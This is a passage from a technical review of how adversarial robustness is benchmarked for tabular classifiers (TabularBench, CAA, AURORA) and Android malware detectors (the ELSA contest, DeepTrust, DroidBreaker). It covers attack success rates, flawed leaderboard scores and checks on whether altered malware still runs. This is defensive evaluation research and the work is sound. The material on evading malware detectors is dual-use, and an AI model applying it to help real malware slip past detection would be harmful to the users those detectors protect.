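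TabPFNv2 and TabICL were about as vulnerable as XGBoost. The gradient attack alone would have made TabICL look much more robust, since its accuracy on phishing addresses was 82.9% under CAPGD but 20.2% under CAA. Doubling the number of generations lowered both models' accuracy on phishing addresses further, so even the CAA accuracies overstate their robustness.

The attack also depends on the context. TabPFNv2's accuracy on loans was about 9% when Djilani and colleagues made the adversarial rows using the model's exact context. It was 32.6% when they used a different sample of 10,000 loans, and 46.0% when they used only a tenth of the original context. Anyone submitting such a model to a leaderboard would have to supply the context along with the weights, because the model's answers depend on both.

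A developer can also defend the model by replacing the past rows in its context with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. Using rows made by CAA raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing addresses. With rows made by CAPGD, the model scored 94.7% on phishing addresses under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, barely above the 25.2% it scored with no defence. A leaderboard that ran only CAPGD, the gradient attack, would have ranked this defence near the top.

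An attacker might instead tamper with the context. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies both this threat and changes to the new row, and recommends checking where context rows come from and whether their labels are correct. A leaderboard would need a separate threat model to include attacks on the context.

### No single attack dominates

TabAttackBench compares attacks instead of models. It tested five attacks from image research, plus random noise, on four models and eleven datasets, and measured how often each attack succeeded and how noticeable its changes were. The measures of noticeability were distance from the original record, the number of altered fields, departure from the usual data and changes to fields that vary little.

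Three attacks that cap the change to each field, including projected gradient descent, succeeded most consistently but made conspicuous changes. DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the model's prediction changes, best balanced success rate against how conspicuous the changes were. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which also searches for small changes, fooled three of the four models on nearly every row of one dataset but did little better than noise on some other datasets. No attack was best on both measures across all datasets.

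The attacks also differed in how much they changed categories. Against neural networks, most left them almost untouched, while projected gradient descent altered about half of the columns that encode them. He and colleagues credit this to the attack's ability to navigate discrete values, but the random noise it starts from is a simpler explanation. About half of that noise is negative, and most of these columns start at 0 and can't go lower, so the noise would change roughly half of them before the search began. This would produce fractional categories that no real row contains.

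Some attacks became weaker as the budget grew, as CAA did on the loan data. On one dataset, an iterative attack's success rate against a transformer fell from 100% to about 40% at the largest budget. Smaller steps and twice as many iterations fixed the problem, which supports adjusting the step size automatically, as CAPGD does.

TabAttackBench can't show whether CAA would dominate, because it includes neither CAA nor its components. It also has no tree ensembles, and because it doesn't check domain constraints, some of the rows it counts as successful attacks may be impossible.

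### How far CAA has earned AutoAttack's role

AutoAttack became trusted because it lowered the published scores of 48 out of 49 models. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on networks they had trained themselves, 20 ordinary and 20 adversarially trained. These networks covered only one kind of defence and had no earlier robustness claims to test against. The experiments show that CAA is stronger than previous tabular attacks, but not how it performs against defences that other groups designed.

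CAA has also had little independent testing. Djilani and colleagues extended it to trees and foundation models, but their group includes Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, who developed the 2024 version of CAA. Zeng and colleagues used only CAPGD and left a comparison with CAA and MOEVA to future work. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses a simplified attack inspired by CAPGD and recommends a comparison with the full versions.

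The most informative outside test covers only MOEVA. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the paper's own gradient attack, CAPx, which increases a rule's weight for as long as the row keeps breaking it, instead of giving every rule the same fixed weight as CPGD does. With a small search budget, CAPx succeeded on 45.2% of rows in the loans dataset and MOEVA on 19.4%. With more iterations and a population ten times as large, MOEVA reached 69.4% and CAPx 56.6%, though each MOEVA step took about six times as long. On four other datasets, the two were within 1.2 points of each other at the larger budget. The ranking of attacks on loans depends on how much computation the evaluator allows, and CAPx might succeed on some rows where CAA fails.

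CaFA, from Ben-Tov and colleagues, is a rival to CAA. It alters a row with a gradient attack, then uses a logic solver to find nearby values that satisfy the rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA for its tabular tests. Djilani and colleagues considered CaFA but found that its tool for extracting rules couldn't handle the number of constraints in their datasets, so they didn't compare it with CAA.

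CAA is the best-supported choice for neural networks on data with explicit rules, and a leaderboard could reasonably require it as a minimum. It isn't yet as trusted as AutoAttack is for images, and its scores for trees need particular caution. Maintainers could strengthen it now by adding adversarial rows generated against other models and by running longer searches on any model that seems unusually robust. A group that didn't help build CAA still needs to use it to re-evaluate published tabular defences.

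## Choosing a score that a useless model cannot win

Even with a strong attack, a leaderboard with a poor score can make a useless model look robust. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that gives every photograph the same label is right 10% of the time. Tabular datasets often have only two classes, and the attacker usually cares about just one of them, so a classifier that always gives the same answer can score 100%. This happens in the published results of TabularBench, the closest copy of RobustBench for tables.

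### What TabularBench contains

Like RobustBench, TabularBench has a public leaderboard and downloadable models, and it adds datasets with their rules written as code. Each dataset has a critical class, such as botnet traffic or loans that later defaulted, and the attacker tries to make a case from that class look harmless.

| Dataset | Rows | Fields | Rules | Share in the critical class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
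| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| Intensive-care patients | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |
| Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | about half |

Simonetto and colleagues trained the same five kinds of neural network they had used to test CAA. They trained each one with and without adversarial examples, and with either no synthetic rows or rows from one of six generators, which makes 70 combinations per dataset. The detailed results cover 270 models because they omit the malware data and one generator for the botnet data. The leaderboard has no tree ensembles.

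Adversarial training often helped a great deal, but not always. The table gives accuracy under CAA without synthetic rows.

| Network | Loans, standard training | Loans, adversarial training | Phishing, standard training | Phishing, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
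| STG | 53.6% | 12.1% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 91.8% |

TabTransformer's accuracy on unaltered loans also rose, from 69.5% to 73.9%, which would be surprising for an image model. These figures cover only loans that defaulted. Over all loans, however, its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.0%, and the share of good borrowers it would refuse rose from about 38% to 45%. The extra refusals are far too few to explain the gain in robustness.

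Synthetic rows sometimes made a large difference. With rows from the CTGAN generator, the adversarially trained VIME network's robust accuracy on loans rose from 10.4% to 76.8%, while the share of good borrowers it would refuse rose from about 35% to 53%. No generator was best everywhere, but the simplest method, Cutmix, which mixes half the fields of two rows from the same class, came first in 7 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

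### How ignoring the rules changes the ranking

Simonetto and colleagues also ran an attack that ignored the rules. Its results on the loan data would have led a developer to choose the wrong network.

| Network, standard training | Accuracy when the attack ignores the rules | Accuracy when the attack follows them |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% |
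| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% |

STG moves from last place to first. The middle column matches each network's accuracy on unaltered loans, so the attack evidently found no valid row that fooled any of them, and ranking the networks by that column is the same as ranking them by clean accuracy.

The problem is smaller for defended models. Across the loan models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.15 after standard training and 0.76 after adversarial training. A leaderboard still needs the stricter attack, because it has to compare defended models with undefended ones.

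### What the score leaves out

TabularBench's main score is the share of critical cases that a model still catches under attack. With n₊ critical cases and Δ(xᵢ) for the valid changes to case i, it estimates:

$$\mathrm{score}(f)=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{critical}}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=\text{critical}\big]$$

A case that the model misses without any attack counts as a failure for the model. An invalid row counts as a failed attack, which is reasonable where a monitoring system would quarantine an impossible row before it reached the model.

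Attacking only the critical class also makes sense, since a fraudster gains nothing when the bank blocks an honest customer's payment. But the formula leaves out harmless cases, so false alarms don't affect the score. A model that flags every case gets a perfect score, and no attack can lower it.

Of the 270 models, 17 have a robust accuracy of 100%: six on botnet traffic, one on loans and ten on patients. All 17 flag every case or nearly every case. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose answers carry no information, is at most 0.008. Simonetto and colleagues left such models out of their main charts. The leaderboard has columns for precision, overall accuracy and the Matthews coefficient, but it ranks models by robust accuracy.

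### The botnet leaderboard

The ranking can also go wrong when no model has collapsed completely. The paper reproduces the June 2024 botnet leaderboard for the STG networks only. The test data has about 55,000 connections, of which 407 belong to a botnet.

The first-place network catches 400 of the 407, with or without an attack. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 1.27%, so it must raise about 31,500 alarms (400 / 0.0127), of which about 31,100 are false. The same calculation gives the other rows.

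| Place | Botnet connections caught under attack | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | about 31,100 | 1.3% | 43.6% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 391 | about 6,000 | 6.1% | 89.0% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 391 | about 3,900 | 9.2% | 93.0% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 388 | 7 | 98.2% | 99.95% | 0.97 |

The top-ranked model catches 12 more botnet connections than the fourth-ranked model, but it raises roughly 2,600 extra false alarms for each additional connection it catches. Nobody running a computer network would accept that trade. Ranking by the Matthews coefficient would exactly reverse the order.

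The attack also barely affects this ranking. The first and fourth networks each catch as many connections under attack as without one, so the difference between them comes entirely from how readily they raise an alarm.

Overall accuracy would be no better as the main score. Botnet traffic is so rare that a model which never raises an alarm is right on 99.3% of connections and would beat the first three networks in the table.

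Much of the problem is the cut-off score above which a network raises an alarm. Given a random botnet connection and a random harmless one, the first-place network scores the botnet connection higher 98.1% of the time, and the fourth-place network does so 98.5% of the time. The two networks therefore order connections about equally well, and a higher cut-off might make the first-place network useful. A higher cut-off might also help some collapsed models. One VIME network flags nearly all traffic but orders 95.0% of such pairs correctly.

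### When every model looks robust

On the malware data, every undefended network kept at least 93% accuracy under attack, and none lost more than two points. Simonetto and colleagues concluded that all the malware models were completely robust and left the dataset out of their study of defences. The result could also mean that the budget was too small or the attack too weak.

The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would be very restrictive here. Many of the fields record which system functions a program imports. If each of these fields is 0 or 1, adding one import moves the row by 1, which is twice the budget, so the attacker could change only fields such as the proportion of each byte value. The malware test may not have used 0.5, however. The paper's chart of malware results covers budgets up to 50, while the charts for the other datasets stop at 5. A budget of 5 would allow 25 new imports, since 25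 changes of size 1 have an ℓ2 length of √25 = 5.

The attack also faced a much harder search on the malware data. CAA's genetic stage tries about 10,000 altered versions of each row, too few to test each of the 24,222 fields even once individually. Most fields appear in all seven rules, so many changes to one field probably require changes to others to keep the row valid. Some of the networks tested on botnet data looked perfectly robust until Simonetto and colleagues ran the genetic search, so high accuracy on the malware data may likewise reflect a weak attack.

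Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy describe the malware data more cautiously in the conference version of *TabularBench*. They call it very robust to CAA, say that attacking it takes an extremely large amount of computation, and recommend it for testing future attacks. Attacking 1,000 rows took 936 to 4,008 seconds per network, compared with at most 182 seconds on any other dataset. They also acknowledge using no adaptive attacks.

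One way to test the attack is to raise the budget until the attacker could turn a malicious row into a real harmless one without changing any immutable field. A successful change must then exist, provided the model classifies the harmless row correctly. If accuracy still stays high, the search is failing to find such changes.

Outsiders can also submit a better attack. According to TabularBench's *Attacks* page, the maintainers check each submission and run it on the benchmark's models. So far, the documentation lists only three attacks, CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA, all from Simonetto's group.

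### Discounting implausible rows instead of rejecting them

TabularBench either counts an altered row fully or rejects it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduces AURORA, a tool that gives less weight to attacks that make large changes. AURORA measures distance by adding the scaled change in the numeric fields to the number of category columns that change. Switching one category changes two columns, so it adds 2 to the distance.

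AURORA then sets a threshold T for an acceptable distance. With C categorical fields and Xⱼ for the values of numeric field j in the unaltered data:

$$T=2C+\sum_j\big|\mathrm{median}(X_j)\big|$$

If x is the amount by which the distance exceeds T, the weight is:

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=0\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{0.9\,x}{T} & \text{if } 0<x\le T\\[6pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(x-T/2)} & \text{if } x>T\end{cases}$$

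Suppose a loan dataset has two categorical fields and two numeric fields, and the numeric fields have scaled medians of 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold is 2 × 2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 5. AURORA computes a weight from the median distance of the rows an attack altered, then multiplies the attack's success rate by that weight.

| Median distance | Excess over the threshold | Weight | An 80% success rate counts as |
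|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 44% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 105 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.2% |

AURORA penalises each impossible category in a row, such as a borrower who both rents and owns. The penalty is a tenth of the threshold times the number of categorical fields, or 1 in this example. But AURORA adds it only if the distance already exceeds the threshold, so an impossible row at a distance of 4 still counts in full. The threshold is also high enough to let an attacker switch every category at once. Because AURORA doesn't check relationships between fields, a loan with the wrong instalment can also count in full.

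AURORA's final score runs from 0 to 100. It is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often an attack forces the class the attacker wants, how often it changes the model's answer, and how much accuracy the model loses relative to its clean accuracy. AURORA discounts the first two percentages but not the third. The paper tested a tree ensemble for detecting network intrusions, using 1,000 rows with four fields. It reports an average over all attacks and a worst case, which uses the most effective attack for each percentage.

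| Attacks used | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions, ignoring the constraints | 83 | 73 |

In the lower row, the original HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The discount reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%, which amounts to rejecting the rows. But the loss of accuracy still counted in full and lowered the score by 27 points. Rejecting the impossible rows throughout would have given a score close to 100. Neither score reflects the model's robustness, which was poor against attacks that produced realistic rows. The paper warns that someone using these unsuitable attacks could mistake the model for a robust one.

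The upper row is a clear case for worst-case scoring. One attack changed 89.2% of the model's answers, and another changed none. Leaving out the failed attack would lower the average from 65 to about 54 and change AURORA's verdict from "robust" to "moderately robust", although the model would be the same. The worst-case score would stay at 13. It could fall further if AURORA combined the attacks input by input, as RobustBench does, instead of using only the strongest attack.

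The discount is also hard to reconcile with worst-case scoring. An attack on a bank succeeds completely if the bank's system accepts the altered application and the model approves it, and fails if the system rejects the application. A weight of 0.55 would make sense if it estimated the probability that an altered row gets through, but AURORA calculates its weights from a formula based on distance, and the paper doesn't compare them with how often reviewers or monitoring systems catch such rows.

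The argument for a discount is stronger where nobody knows the exact rules, or where a row is merely odd. Rejection treats a row just outside the budget as worthless and one just inside it as a full success. But distance may be a poor measure of oddness because, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, a very small change can break a rule that experts expect to hold. Reporting success and noticeability separately, as He and colleagues do, avoids the need for a weight. A leaderboard could reject rows that break a known rule and report robust accuracy at several budgets.

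### Scores that resist useless models

A maintainer can test a proposed score by entering two dummy models, one that flags every case and one that flags none. If either ranks near the top, the score needs changing. Robust accuracy on the critical class fails this test because the model that flags everything ranks too high, and overall accuracy on botnet traffic fails because the model that flags nothing does.

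The most direct remedy is a limit on false alarms, such as the 1% limit in a contest for Android malware detectors. On the botnet data, a 1% limit would allow about 547 false alarms and exclude the first three networks in the table above. The new leader among all 60 botnet models would be an adversarially trained RLN network with 97.5% robust accuracy. It catches about 397 botnet connections, only three fewer than the STG leader, and raises about 46 false alarms.

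The same ceiling would be useless for loans. Even the undefended TabTransformer would refuse about 38% of good borrowers, and the only networks that would refuse fewer than 1% approve almost every loan. The ceiling therefore has to reflect what users of each system can tolerate. It would also be fairer to adjust each model's cut-off to meet the ceiling before the attack, so that a badly placed cut-off doesn't disqualify a good model. The maintainers would have to choose the cut-off on separate data and then run the attack against the adjusted model.

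Requiring a minimum clean accuracy can work where the classes are balanced, as they are for phishing addresses, but the choice of minimum can determine which model ranks first.

| Minimum clean accuracy | Leading phishing model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | TabNet, standard training with synthetic rows | 95.2% | 61.2% |
| 85% | STG, adversarial training | 90.0% | 86.2% |
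| 90% | STG, standard training with synthetic rows | 74.5% | 90.3% |

Raising the minimum from 85% to 90% lowers robust accuracy by 15.5 points, so maintainers should publish the whole trade-off, not just the winner at one setting. For unbalanced data, they could set the minimum on the Matthews coefficient or on the accuracy for each class.

None of these limits would reveal an attack that can't produce valid rows. A leaderboard should therefore report, for each model, the share of altered rows that satisfied the rules and stayed within the budget. If a model still detects 95% of malicious programs and nearly all the altered rows were valid, the attack has at least tested the model. If almost none were valid, the maintainers should mark the score as unreliable, as RobustBench does when Square Attack exposes a possible fault in the gradient-based attacks.

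## Checking that attacked inputs still work: malware detection

TabularBench's malware test changes feature values without building a program that has them, so it can't show whether the altered malware would still run. An Android benchmark from ELSA (the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, an EU research project) tests detectors on both altered features and altered apps. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a contest using it at the SaTML security conference in April 2025.

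### The ELSA benchmark

Detectors in this benchmark must classify an app from its files, without running it. The standard features are named after DREBIN, the 2014 detector that introduced them. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular item, such as a permission to send text messages, a call to a system function or a web address, and 0 otherwise. The training data has 1,461,078 of these features.

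Entrants train on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The two attack tracks use 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious test apps from 2020 to 2022. The labels come from VirusTotal, which runs files through about 70 antivirus scanners. An app counts as harmless if no scanner flags it and as malicious if at least ten do. ELSA leaves out apps flagged by one to nine scanners. This avoids doubtful labels but also removes the apps that are hardest to judge, so detectors would probably do worse on a full sample.

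| Track | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature-space attack | 25, 50 or 100 feature values of each malicious app | Share of malware still caught at 100 changes |
| 2. Problem-space attack | The app file itself | Share of malware still caught |
| 3. Drift | Nothing, but the apps become newer over four rounds | Area under the curve of F1 scores |

In the first two tracks, a detector may flag at most 1% of harmless apps, or 50 of the 5,000. Entrants can't use whitelists, blacklists or signatures of known malware. There is no rule about gradients, so tree ensembles can take part.

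The attack in Track 1 is a genetic search, like MOEVA for tabular data. It starts from features found in harmless apps and uses the detector's malware score to guide the search. It can add some types of feature but not remove them. ELSA's rules set a white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows the model itself, but this attack is black-box and uses only the scores. This makes the results more likely to overstate robustness.

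### Results of the 2025 contest

A detector called DeepTrust won Track 1. The paper *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) compares it with the other entries and the organisers' two baselines, DREBIN and SecSVM. Both baselines are linear models, but SecSVM spreads its weight more evenly over the features, so changing a few of them affects its output less. Among the other entries, SVM-CB limits the weight of features that are unstable over time, and C-PCT is a network trained on new data in a way meant to preserve its earlier correct answers.

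| Detector | False alarms (of 5,000) | Caught, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Track 2 attack | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.782 |
| SecSVM | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 41 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
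| DREBIN | 18 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |

DeepTrust didn't compete in Track 2, so its result there is unofficial. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested XGBoost outside the contest. It caught 73.4% of malware without an attack and 0.2% after 25 changes.

At 100 changes, DeepTrust still caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps and SecSVM caught 68. The comparison slightly favours DeepTrust because it came within one false alarm of the limit, while SecSVM raised only 22. SecSVM's developers could have lowered its cut-off to catch more malware, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

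The two attack tracks also rank the detectors differently. C-PCT does much worse than SecSVM when the attack changes features, but much better when it changes apps. A leaderboard with only a feature-space attack would not have shown this reversal.

### Time drift as a separate test

Software changes even when nobody is attacking a particular detector. Track 3 measures how these changes affect detection using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A drift score from 0 to 1 summarises F1 over the four rounds. Track 3 involves no search for a worst case, so it resembles RobustBench's leaderboards for fog and blur more than those for adversarial changes.

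DREBIN had the best drift score but detected no malware in Track 1 at 100 changes. Resistance to drift is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack, and a benchmark needs to test both.

New features are one cause of drift. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) examined four years of Google Play apps and found that 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. Most detectors fix their list of features during training, so they can't use the new ones. *McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. They performed far worse than on apps from the training period, but the most distant years weren't always the worst, so results from a single later test set could be misleading.

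Drift also affects the attack tracks, because their test apps are newer than the training apps. Random splits avoid this but are less realistic, since a detector can then train on apps newer than those it is tested on.

### Is the winning cascade robust?

DeepTrust consists of two neural networks that score an app in sequence, each giving a malware score from 0 to 1. Both networks had adversarial training, and the first had a stronger form of it.

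1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust outputs that score and flags the app.
2. Otherwise, if the second network's score is at least 0.5, DeepTrust outputs the second score and flags the app.
3. If neither happens, an anomaly detector trained on harmless apps determines which network's score to output. DeepTrust flags the app if that score is at least 0.5.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this arrangement hinders an attacker who modifies an app step by step to lower its score. An ordinary ensemble averages its members' scores, so the attacker can keep lowering that average. In the cascade, once the attacker fools the first network, the score comes from another one. The attacker doesn't know which network produced the score, and changes that helped against one may not help against the other.

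Suppose an altered app scores 0.80 on the first network and 0.90 on the second. A further change lowers the first score to 0.75. The attack has made progress, but the reported score now comes from the second network, so it rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A search that favours low scores will tend to discard the change.

This is closely related to gradient masking. Part of the protection could still be real, because an app has to get past both networks with the same 100 changes. Any app that fools the cascade must also fool the second network, so the cascade is at least as robust as that network. That is a weak guarantee, because the second network alone caught only 4.3% of malware at 100 changes. The first network alone caught 12.4%, with 85 false alarms. The contest results can't show how much of the rise to 19.9% comes from the harder task and how much from the confused search.

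Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested cascades that combined a normally trained network with a more robust one. They relaxed the limit on false alarms for these experiments.

| Detector | False alarms (of 5,000) | Caught, no attack | 25 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network A alone | 53 | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| Cascade with A | 83 | 85.0% | 40.1% | 10.6% |
| Average of A and the normal network | 26 | 79.6% | 21.3% | 5.8% |
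| Robust network B alone | 78 | 84.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% |
| Cascade with B | 60 | 82.2% | 37.1% | 10.4% |

The cascades did much better than averaging, but at 100 changes they improved on the robust network by less than a point. The cascade with A gained more at 25 changes, but it raised 30 more false alarms, so some of that gain may come from flagging apps more readily. The cascade with B caught slightly less malware than B alone at 25 changes.

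Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute the benefit to networks that represent apps differently, but their own measurements raise some doubt about this for the winning entry. Even the least similar pair of networks in these experiments had scores with a correlation of 0.82, and plots showed that adversarially trained networks organise apps similarly. Both networks in the winning cascade were adversarially trained.

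Combined defences have a poor record on images. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling all three at once required 60% larger changes, but images that fooled one detector often fooled the others too. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke included an ensemble designed to make its networks more diverse.

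RobustBench's entry restrictions would probably not exclude DeepTrust. It gives the same answer every time, it runs no optimisation loop, and both networks have ordinary gradients. The anomaly detector is tree-based, but it only helps choose between the two scores. A cascade could still mislead a standard attack, though, which is what Croce and colleagues wanted the restrictions to prevent. A malware leaderboard would need another rule, such as requiring entrants to give the evaluator every component's score.

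With those scores, the maintainers could run a search that measures progress against both networks at once. They could also test the cascade on apps altered to fool each network separately, which would take very little work. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report neither test, and nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on DeepTrust since. Its 19.9% is the best contest result, but only a loose upper bound on robustness.

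### Published defences under tailored attacks

Other Android defences have had such a test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked eight detectors with a new white-box method called σ-binary. Five of the detectors include a second model that detects signs of tampering, some alongside adversarial training. For these five, the study compared an attack that ignored the second model with one designed to fool both models. The study used 10,000 DREBIN features and treated every suspicious app as malicious.

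The table shows how often the attack succeeded, so lower numbers are better for the defence.

| Defence | Attack ignores second model, unlimited changes | Tailored, up to 10 changes | Tailored, up to 50 | Tailored, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE (second model) | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA (second model) | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN⁺ (second model) | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
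| ICNN (second model) | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM (adversarial training) | – | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training) | – | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA (both) | 3.3% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

PAD-SMA is the most relevant case for DeepTrust. Its developers had reported that 15 gradient-based attacks, with no limit on changes, succeeded less than 16.6% of the time. The attack that ignored PAD-SMA's second model succeeded only 3.3% of the time, but the tailored version reached 94.6%. DeepTrust may not fall as far, but its contest score also comes from an attack that did not account for its structure.

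The ranking of the defences depends on the attacker's budget. PAD-SMA leads by two points when the attacker can make unlimited changes, but AT-MaxMA is clearly better at budgets of 10 and 50. The unlimited results are also a poor guide to realistic attacks, since an attacker who could alter every feature could simply copy a harmless app.

The eight detectors flagged 3.1% to 10.6% of harmless apps, so none would have met ELSA's 1% limit at these settings. Reducing their false alarms would probably make them easier to evade. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi split their apps, which date from 2011 to 2018, at random instead of by date.

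Their study shows that rounding can also make a network look more robust than it is. Gradient attacks produce fractional values, which an evaluator has to round to 0 or 1. With an older rounding method, one standard attack fooled the undefended network only 49.5% of the time, so the network appeared to stop about half of the attacks. With the new method, which takes account of how much each feature changed, the same attack succeeded every time.

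Some defences don't depend on the quality of the search. Herzog and colleagues designed a detector, MalSets, whose score can't fall when an attacker adds features. It converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position and combines these so that a larger value never lowers the malware score. If S is the original set of features and S′ a larger set that contains it, then:

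$$S\subseteq S'\;\Rightarrow\; f(S)\le f(S')$$

If MalSets detects a piece of malware, it will still detect it after an attacker adds features, even if the attacker knows the whole model. Earlier detectors with this property lost accuracy because they couldn't treat harmless features as evidence that an app was safe, but Herzog and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy for MalSets. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise features. A leaderboard could list it as a certificate for additions only, next to the result of an attack that can also remove features.

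### Apps that install but no longer work

If an attack breaks the malware, the benchmark counts a harmless file as a successful evasion, which makes detectors look weaker than they are. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that this had happened often in earlier work. Their group includes two of the contest's organisers.

Most earlier studies checked only that an altered app could be rebuilt and installed, and sometimes that it opened. These checks can miss malicious code that runs in the background. Scano and colleagues therefore ran both the original and altered versions of each app. They used a physical phone because some malware behaves differently on a simulated one. One program explored both versions' menus and buttons in the same order for four minutes, while another recorded calls to security-related Android functions.

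An altered app passed if it met three conditions:

- the phone's log contained no fatal errors
- the code that the attack had inserted as camouflage didn't run
- every monitored function that ran in the original also ran in the altered version

They applied this test to their own attack framework, DroidBreaker, and to three earlier attacks. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues transplants code from harmless apps. As published, it produced 4 apps from 100 attempts against DREBIN, none of which ran, and no apps against SecSVM. Scano and colleagues then repaired it twice. ADE produced no working files from their own data, so they used altered apps released by its developers.

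| Attack | Passed the install check | Ran without errors | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

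An install check isn't enough, since every app in the second row passed it but none could run. In the third row, all the apps ran, but many no longer did everything the original did. Scano and colleagues report 32 working apps for this attack in their table but 38 in their text, so the working share is either 64% or 76%.

Broken apps can greatly change a detector's score. On one of the two datasets, AdvDroidZero fooled DREBIN on 84% of apps, so DREBIN seemed to catch 16%. Adjusting for broken apps lowered AdvDroidZero's success rate to 48%, which would mean that DREBIN caught 52%. But DroidBreaker succeeded on 86% of apps after the same adjustment, so DREBIN caught at most about 14%. The unadjusted 16% was close to this only because the broken apps lowered DREBIN's apparent detection rate by about as much as AdvDroidZero's weakness raised it.

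These adjusted rates are approximate. Scano and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by its average share of working apps, which assumes that broken apps are equally common among successful and failed attacks. If apps with more changes are both more likely to evade detection and more likely to break, the adjustment is too small. With only 50 apps per test, AdvDroidZero's working share of 56% also has a margin of error of about 14 points. Running every app that evaded detection and counting only those that work would be better.

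Comparing run-time behaviour can also wrongly pass or wrongly fail a program. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which used a similar comparison for Windows malware, cautions that two programs may match in one environment and differ in another. Scano and colleagues trace two of DroidBreaker's four failures on the first dataset to apps that broke when unpacked and rebuilt without any changes, and the other two to gaps in the recording tool. A benchmark could measure such errors by running each original twice and including a rebuilt but otherwise unchanged copy.

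ELSA's Track 2 has a weaker check. According to Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, its software tries each possible change on a copy of the app and keeps those that cause no build errors, which they say ensures that the altered apps work. But Scano and colleagues' results show that an app can build and still fail when it runs. Changes that are safe one at a time may also conflict when combined. Some of the evasions in Track 2 may therefore be broken apps. This can't explain DeepTrust's high score of 77.7%, because broken apps that evade detection lower a detector's score. The high score could come from real robustness or from the cascade interfering with the attack's search.

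The budget also needs to be checked on the finished app. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack against DREBIN was meant to change 5.0 features on average, but Scano and colleagues counted 20.7 once the transplanted code had brought in its dependencies. ELSA's rules for Track 2 limit the amount of data an attack can inject, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the limit as 100 features. These two limits can allow very different attacks. To enforce either one, the maintainers would have to measure the rebuilt app rather than rely on the attack's own list of changes.

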